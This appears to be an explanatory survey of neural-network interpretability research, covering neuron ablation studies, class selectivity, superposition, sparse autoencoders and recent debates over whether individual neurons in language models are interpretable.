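Radford and colleagues took this to mean that the unit contained almost all of the network's information about sentiment. But some of the other units could hold copies of the same information, so the figures show only that the other units add little. The steering test is more informative because it shows that the unit can influence the output, which accuracy alone could not show. When the researchers fixed the unit at 1, the network generated positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, it generated negative ones. The effect was imperfect, with sentences such as "Great little item." in some of the negative samples, and the other 4,095 units remained unexplained.

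In transformers, researchers studied attention heads. Each attention layer has several, each with its own attention weights. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined all 144 heads in a version of BERT. For each word, they took the word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of a grammatical relation, and checked the prediction against sentences that linguists had annotated. They compared the heads with the best fixed-position rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

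| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-position rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and its determiner ("the dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Verb and its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun ("school bus") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The best results are striking because nobody had trained BERT on grammar. But for some relations the best head barely beat the simple rule, and no head was good at grammar in general. For words other than nouns, the direct-object head put most of its attention on a marker that separates texts. Changing the attention to that marker had little effect on BERT's output, so Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to it when their function doesn't apply.

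### What probing can and cannot show

If information about grammar is spread over many heads, examining them one at a time will miss much of it. Clark and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's internal values while the network stays fixed. Their probe combined the attention weights of all 144 heads with data about the words, and correctly identified which word each word depends on 77% of the time.

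One objection to probes is that they may learn the task themselves from their labelled training examples. A simple rule, such as linking "the" to a nearby noun, can get many answers right without BERT. Clark and colleagues therefore compared their probe with a classifier that saw only the words and the distances between them. They also ran the probe on a BERT with trained word and position vectors but otherwise random weights, because such baselines had done surprisingly well in other probing studies. The probe on the fully trained BERT clearly outperformed both baselines.

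These controls do not show that BERT uses the information. A probe would succeed even on the first neuron in Wu and colleagues' example, which has no effect on the output. Researchers also have to choose in advance which property to look for. Clark and colleagues trained nothing to get the single-head results, so those results avoid the worry that the probe itself learned the task, but the other two objections still apply.

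### *Zoom In*

By 2020 researchers had found many interpretable parts but disagreed about what they showed. Some took meaningful neurons for granted, while others thought that networks mainly responded to texture, or that interpretable neurons mattered less than uninterpretable ones. Researchers even disputed the term "object detector", as the title of *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) shows. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) organised the separate findings into a research programme with three explicit claims. It claimed that features, many of them single neurons, are the basic units of networks, that people can understand the circuits these features form, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The evidence for the third claim was only anecdotal.

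They set a higher standard of evidence than most earlier work. Their main example was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. They gave seven arguments that these units detect curves:

- Images generated to activate a unit show curves.
- The photographs that activate it most contain curves in the expected orientation.
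- It responds to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As an image rotates, one unit gradually stops responding and the unit for the next orientation takes over.
- The weights from the previous layer combine simpler line and curve detectors along the path of the curve.
- Later units that use it detect shapes with curves, such as circles and spirals.
- When the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, the new units behaved much like the originals.

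The last three arguments address how the network computes a unit's response and uses it, rather than just what the unit responds to. A car detector, for example, has weights that make it respond to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In a four-layer circuit, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right and suppress each other, and later units combine their outputs. Researchers can test such explanations by editing a circuit's weights, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the result.

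Another family of units responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected this feature and were confused by it at first. The feature is a small piece of evidence about Humphreys's suggestion that networks may represent the world in ways humans cannot interpret, because the representation was unfamiliar but people could learn to understand it.

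This work answers half of Besold and Uckelman's claim. Some units do respond to nameable properties, including on new images, and the rotation experiment makes coincidence unlikely. These findings don't show whether networks depend on those units, which researchers were already testing by removing them.

The evidence did not establish that most units are meaningful. Raters could describe about 64% of AlexNet's convolutional units, but only from the images that activated them most. Olah and colleagues believed the typical neuron or direction was understandable, but they based this on thousands of hours of studying neurons and gave no count. They also found neurons that responded to several unrelated things, which they considered a major obstacle. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since reopened the question for language models.

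No one could yet follow a whole computation either. Even the curve detectors received many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand, and their description of the dog-head circuit left out more direct connections between its parts. Explaining how the network recognises a pomeranian would require connecting such circuits from the pixels to the answer, and they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model.

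## Do neurons that respond to one concept matter to what the network does?

A neuron can respond to lamps even if the network would work just as well without it. Starting in 2013, researchers tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one concept contribute more to a network's output than other neurons. Their results seemed to conflict, largely because the experiments measured different things.

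### Random directions

Researchers usually interpreted a neuron by finding the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions, which are weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer with weights chosen at random. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The results were similar for photographs in AlexNet. They concluded that the meaning is in "the space, rather than the individual units".

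This cast doubt on any attempt to explain a network neuron by neuron. A layer with 256 neurons has infinitely many directions, and the neurons are only 256 of them. If all the directions look equally meaningful, listing what each neuron responds to is an arbitrary way to divide up the layer.

However, they judged meaning by looking at a few rows of top images. A layer tends to give similar images similar activations, so the images furthest along almost any direction will have something in common. The experiment is therefore better evidence that top images are a weak test of meaning than that neurons are meaningless. Network Dissection's rotation test later used labelled images and found that mixtures of neurons matched far fewer concepts than single neurons did. ReLU also gives a reason to expect neurons to be special, because it acts on each neuron separately. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023)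 compared image networks trained from different random starting points and found that the networks matched each other better neuron by neuron than after a rotation. The rotation would have made no difference if neurons were arbitrary directions.

### Removing selective neurons

Even if neurons are special directions, the network may not need the ones that people can interpret. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this using a class selectivity index:

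selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Suppose a network sorts images into five kinds of animal, including cats, and five kinds of vehicle:

| Neuron | Average for cats | Average for each other animal | Average for each vehicle | Selectivity |
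|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Neuron B has the lowest score of the three, though it may be the most useful because it separates animals from vehicles. Neuron C has a perfect score but is hardly ever active. Morcos and colleagues recognised that the index undervalues neurons with information about many classes, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class. They got similar results.

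Researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship.

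Morcos and colleagues also compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks that had memorised their training examples. To force a network to memorise, they shuffled some or all of the labels. They then removed neurons in random order and measured accuracy on the training examples. The memorising networks generally lost accuracy faster. Among 200 networks with the same design trained on correct labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst, though the difference was smaller.

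Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to destroy something the network needs. The neurons in a good network can still be meaningful. If ten of them all detect wheels, the network can lose any one without much harm.

This duplication is a problem for experiments that remove one neuron at a time. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) therefore removed neurons cumulatively, in order of selectivity. When they ranked all the neurons in a network together, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the more selective neurons did more damage, at least in networks that used ReLU.

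Both results can be true because layers differ in how selective their neurons are and in how much removing a neuron lowers accuracy. Suppose an early layer has two neurons with selectivity 0.1 and 0.3, and removing each on its own lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. A late layer has two with selectivity 0.6 and 0.8, and removing each lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, even though selective neurons seem to matter less when all four are compared. Amjad and colleagues studied only small, fully connected networks, so their result does not show that the same holds in large convolutional ones.

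### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected that removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing the average. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class lowers the average over 365 classes by about 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

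With 365 classes, the largest drop will be large partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random directions instead of units, and the largest drops were smaller. They also trained a classifier to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal, based on how well the unit matched each Network Dissection concept. On units from two new networks, it was right 39% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess. The concepts that matched a unit therefore helped to predict which class its removal would harm most.

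Zhou and colleagues agreed that selectivity does not predict a unit's effect on overall accuracy, but found that it does predict the largest drop in accuracy for any one class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, replied that this relationship was real but weak, with a correlation of about 0.22 in absolute value. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

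Bau and colleagues later removed groups of the 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer. They ranked the units by how much each one's removal hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes, then tested the groups on new images:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
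| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four units, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, reduced ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Accuracy on each of the other scenes also depended mostly on a few units.

Units that were important to many scenes also tended to match a concept better than units important to one scene or none. This helps to explain why Morcos and colleagues found little link between a neuron's class selectivity and its importance. A snow detector is useful for recognising ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths, but it gets a low class selectivity score because it responds to all of them. Many of the neurons that people find easiest to interpret will score low for the same reason.

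### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron it was trained with, but not whether it needed to develop such neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity,

so a negative α discourages class selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

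In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy on new images from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network, and it fell when selectivity was reduced below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the lowest setting tested, and at a high setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

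The training might only have moved selectivity from single neurons to mixtures of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the most selective mixtures. These also became less selective, though not by much in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment shows that an image classifier can work well with few class-selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. A network with low class selectivity could also have many neurons that detect features such as snow or fur.

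Training may produce class-selective neurons because the network needs them early on, even if most are unnecessary later. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then soon fell in the early and middle layers. Strongly discouraging selectivity in those layers from the start damaged the final network, but doing so after the first pass made little difference. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons left in those layers are remnants of a stage when the network needed them. In the last group of layers, selectivity stayed high, and throughout training, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones.

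### How selective are "object detectors"?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues questioned whether the supposedly selective units were selective. They recorded AlexNet's activations for about 720,000 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly and compared several measures of selectivity on the same units.

One unit that looked like a detector for monarch butterflies also responded to many other images. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, and its class selectivity index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the data, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. More than 120,000 images activated it to some degree, nearly all of them showing something else. An index of 0.92 means only that the average activation for monarchs was 24 times the average for other classes,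 which is possible even if many other images activate the unit strongly.

Gale and colleagues also chose the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, and found that over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. This figure makes the unit look worse than it is, because monarchs were so rare in the data. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and only 1% of other images, about 85% of the images it responded to would not be monarchs. Gale and colleagues calculated that the percentage of monarchs scoring above the threshold was 82 points higher than the percentage of other images that did, so the unit's response is good evidence that an image shows a monarch, even though it can't reliably identify one by itself.

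Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers images generated to activate each unit, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. In the last convolutional layer, fewer than 5% of the units got a yes from at least 80% of the volunteers. The Network Dissection raters had accepted descriptions for most units in this layer, but they saw real photographs and could accept colours and textures, which Gale and colleagues told their volunteers not to count.

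They inferred that the butterfly unit responds to "some (unknown) features" that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. It might respond to a pattern of orange and black, for example, in which case it could be useful to the network even though "monarch detector" is the wrong name for it. A unit that scores low for every labelled class does not detect any of those classes, but it may still detect something else.

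### From image classifiers to networks in general

In the image classifiers tested, a neuron's class selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, especially in early layers. Most hidden layers in these networks can work with much less selectivity than they normally develop. The images that activate a neuron most can also make it look far more specific than it is. But removing a single unit can severely reduce accuracy on the classes its description suggests.

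Morcos and Barrett (2018) went further in a public summary for DeepMind, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They wrote that interpretable neurons "are no more important than confusing neurons", and mentioned sentiment and parentheses neurons alongside cat neurons. Their experiments covered only image classifiers and selectivity for labelled classes. The original paper included a caveat that the results might not apply to neurons selective for features such as edges or textures. They apparently do not apply to edge orientation. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita, who found that removing units highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones.

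The results for language were mixed from the start. According to Leavitt and Morcos, removing Radford and colleagues' sentiment neuron had unclear effects, but another group found that removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos warned that their own findings might not extend beyond image classification.

In large language models, single neurons can matter a great deal. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models and found that disabling as few as three neurons could make a model with billions of parameters collapse. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing the neurons that reappear in separately trained copies of GPT-2 did much more damage than removing the others. Neither result shows that the important neurons have a clear meaning, since a model might collapse because it loses a signal that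 every later layer needs, whatever that signal represents.

A better test is whether removing neurons selective for a category harms the network's performance on that category in particular. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) removed from an audio model 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz, and this affected classification more than removing random neurons did. Other selective neurons fail similar tests. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identified 36 neurons that respond to speckle, a grainy image noise, but restoring those neurons alone did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image.

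## Why do many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things?

Many neurons seem to have several meanings, which is a problem for the test of removing a neuron to see which category the network gets worse at recognizing. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, the image network in which Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. It responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses this neuron to introduce polysemanticity, the apparent response of one neuron to several unrelated things. Language models have such neurons too. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

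Polysemanticity could have several causes. The neurons might be mixtures of the network's real variables, like the rotated unit u that responded equally to lamps and beds even though its layer had one unit for every concept. The network might also use concepts that people don't recognise. A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. To a researcher who knows little thermodynamics, the examples that activate it would seem to have nothing in common. Or the network might have more features than neurons, so that features have to share neurons. This is the superposition hypothesis, which became the leading explanation after 2022.

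### Storing more features than there are dimensions

To find out whether networks can do this at all, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, with only m numbers, and then tries to recover the original:

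h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points in each direction, and b contains one bias per feature. Training reduces Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², summed over all the inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network always learns the m most important features and ignores the rest. The ReLU lets two features share one dimension. For example, the network can store h = x₁ − x₂ and read the two features back as h and −h. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both values are right. If only the second is active, the readings swap. But if both are fully active, h is 0 and the network recovers neither.

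Five features can share two dimensions if their directions form a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. With directions of length 1, an active feature adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 to those of the other two. This unwanted contribution is interference. A bias of −0.31 removes the positive part of it, and ReLU removes the negative part:

| Feature | Direction | Reading, only 1 active | After bias and ReLU | Reading, 1 and 3 active | After bias and ReLU |
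|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the other four read exactly 0. Feature 1 reads 0.69, but the network can raise that to 1 by making every direction about 1.2 long and the bias −0.45.

Two active features that aren't neighbours cause a serious error. Features 1 and 3 read only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.62. After the bias is applied, only feature 2 remains. No other way of reading h would help, because the directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, so h holds the same two numbers as it would if feature 2 alone were active at 0.62.

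The pentagon is therefore worth using only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active on 4.8% of inputs and two or more on only 0.1%. The network can then store three extra features while rarely making mistakes. But if each is active half the time, two or more are active on 81% of inputs, and the network does better to store just two features properly.

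The trained networks behaved as this reasoning suggests. Elhage and colleagues gave a network 20 features of decreasing importance and only five dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones. As they made the features sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. Many of the properties a language model needs to represent are probably sparse, since few sentences mention any particular town or chemical.

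Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far the result extends to real networks. One reason for caution is that the toy model's hidden layer, h, has no activation function, such as ReLU, to make individual neurons special. The model therefore resembles the residual stream, which only stores and carries information, more closely than it resembles the MLP neurons that Bricken and colleagues found confusing.

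### Can a network compute with overlapping features?

For superposition to explain polysemantic MLP neurons, networks must be able to compute with overlapping features as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues got small networks to compute absolute values this way. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) then worked out how many neurons a network could save in theory. Their task was to detect every pair of features that are active together, as neuron h₂ in the shapes task detected "red" and "box". With one neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues constructed a layer that does the task with a small error, and its number of neurons grows only as fast as the number of features to the power of two thirds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

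They designed those weights by hand, so the result doesn't show whether training finds anything similar. Training seemed to have done so in one network, which appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. But according to the later paper *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, the network's advantage came from an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training task, and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

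Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues define it, also assumes that features are directions, with a longer vector meaning more of the same feature. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These results show that a model need not treat a direction as one concept at every strength. They don't show that models normally store features this way, because he trained the vectors to have these effects and they may look nothing like the activations of an ordinary run. Even if features are directions, people may find them hard to understand, which the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* treats as a separate question.

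### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in overlapping directions, listing what each neuron responds to is the wrong way to describe it, and researchers need to find the directions instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for them:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and save the layer's activations for each token as a vector x.
2. Convert x into a much longer list, f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ). Each entry of f is a candidate feature.
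3. Rebuild the activations from that list, x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Each column of W_d is one feature's direction.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|.
5. Read the texts that activate each feature most, and give it a name if they have something in common.

The first term of the loss in step 4 penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its activation, so the autoencoder uses only a few at a time, and λ controls the strength of this penalty. Developers keep the columns of W_d at a fixed length because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_d to compensate.

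The penalty on activations can also make the autoencoder identify the wrong features. In the pentagon, an autoencoder that receives the activations for features 1 and 3 can rebuild them with a penalty of 2λ by using both, or 0.62λ by using only feature 2, so it will use feature 2 even though that feature is absent. Such exact coincidences should be rarer in layers with thousands of dimensions, but features that often occur together can still cause errors. If "red" and "car" have perpendicular directions and often occur together, the penalty is 1.41λ for one "red car" feature and 2λ for two separate features, so the autoencoder may learn a combined feature that the model doesn't have.

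Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the MLP activations of a one-layer language model, and a rater scored how interpretable the neurons and the autoencoder's features were. As Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, though the rater could form one about the median feature. In the same year as the autoencoder study, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons automatically. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

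These results persuaded many researchers to switch from studying neurons to training dictionaries of features, soon for much larger models. The one-layer result fits superposition well, because directions in the layer looked meaningful even though its individual neurons didn't. It doesn't prove superposition, because training pushes an autoencoder towards features that are rarely active, and these may be easier to describe whatever the model is doing, as Heap and colleagues' experiments with random networks later suggested. The neurons' scores also depended on how the rater examined them.

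### Were the founding examples misread?

Cammarata helped to write *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. In October 2026 he argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for polysemantic neurons. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes his new view that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape found in both. In this view, the neuron always had one meaning and looked polysemantic because people described its images by the objects in them. It is less obvious how a V shape would explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

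Another early example was a circuit in *Zoom In* in which a car detector connected to several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car in an unusual combination of dog neurons from which later neurons could recover it, as superposition would require. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit that meets this requirement.

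The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to be the worst case, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames design faults that made the late layers learn badly, and weak tools that made them look less interpretable than they were. He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements made since then, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

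He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things because they lack room, the small ones should have done so most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds. This is his best evidence against superposition as a general explanation, because the two accounts predict different results. But it comes from one family of image networks, and he judged most of the neurons' meanings himself or with his colleagues.

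For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Unlike the ReLU neurons of older networks, each of its neurons computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

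The 90% figure is higher than it would be if it counted neurons instead of poles, because a neuron with one function when its activation is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative would count as two clean poles. Counting poles is reasonable if researchers keep track of the sign, since the next layer can also distinguish the two. Cammarata warns that the figure also depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

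He explains most of the remaining mixtures by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires related functions as it learns. He followed one neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. Another neuron responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A tool had listed some of its activations as unrelated. The tool looked only at earlier words, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

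These histories explain why some odd mixtures aren't arbitrary, but they alone don't rule out superposition. In the pentagon, two neighbouring features that are active together both read back as 1.00 after the bias of −0.31 is added, because their interference offsets the bias. A network would therefore benefit from giving similar directions to features that often occur together, such as ships and steam engines. If networks do this, they could represent more features than they have neurons and still combine mostly related things.

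### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the selected experts to zero for every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, this would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token about 6% less probability.

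That makes most activations unimportant for most tokens, but it doesn't show whether the rest have a meaning. To find out, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later ones used it, then grouped the activations into "modes" that play the same role. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", a connection that a list of topics would not reveal.

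AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
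- A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass because it uses random text for comparison. If a neuron fires only for Colorado but its description says "American states", the judge would still nearly always be right, because few random passages mention any state. Comparing with passages about Texas and Ohio would expose the mistake. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the simulated activations must have the right effect on the model's predictions. However, it covers only strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues define as those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

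They also included random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. This comparison is necessary because Szegedy and colleagues had found that random directions could look as meaningful as neurons. If the same procedure sorted activity along random directions into equally few modes, the tidy results would come from the procedure, not from anything special about neurons. The baseline would not show whether a learned dictionary describes the same layer better.

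Both publications come from Goodfire, so they are not independent of each other, and the company has a commercial interest in people believing that its kind of work can succeed. These are reasons to look for the same findings from other groups.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026) suggest that much of the confusion about neurons comes from looking only at the inputs that make them fire. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires had not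 mentioned "John".

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is narrower than Cammarata's 90% finding, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated concept in another. Shone and Dunlap also found that people usually have to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many readable neurons. Their work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, which makes it useful corroboration from a company that had done much to promote dictionaries.

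Individual neurons match or beat learned features on some tests and do worse on others. One kind of learned feature comes from transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that keeping only the most active neurons in a layer changes the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with a transcoder does, although the transcoder reproduces the activations more accurately. When a simple classifier has to detect a concept from a few neurons or a few learned features, neurons do as well or better, except on very specific concepts such as particular pairs of words, where they do worse. Individual neurons are polysemantic over a broad range of activation, but their strongest activations can be as consistent as those of transcoder features.

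Experiments suggest that networks can be trained to have cleaner neurons than ordinary networks do. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allows only a fixed number of neurons to be active at once. To test 100 random neurons, a language model described each one based on the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated it. Half of them did, so guessing would score 50%. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time. This score is 43% higher than that of an ordinary network with the same loss, which implies that the ordinary network scored about 61%.

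The 61% figure is hard to reconcile with neurons that are "already clean", but the tests differ. In the test that produced the 61% figure, the examples that activated a neuron included some of its weaker activations, where even Cammarata finds more mixtures. Each description also came from a single request to GPT-4o-mini, a fairly weak model, with no experiments to correct it. The figure may therefore reflect GPT-4o-mini's limits as much as the neurons' behavior.

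### A smaller share but a larger number

Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Both commented before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which answer Potts's objection that the essay was little more than a hunch. His other objection, that it made the problems no easier, has gained support since.

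Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In late November, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at the same 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about 20 times higher. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models:

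| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The original figure of 7.8% also left out an expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chose, but all of the neurons in the always-on expert. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai puts the share of neurons kept at about 18%. When all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

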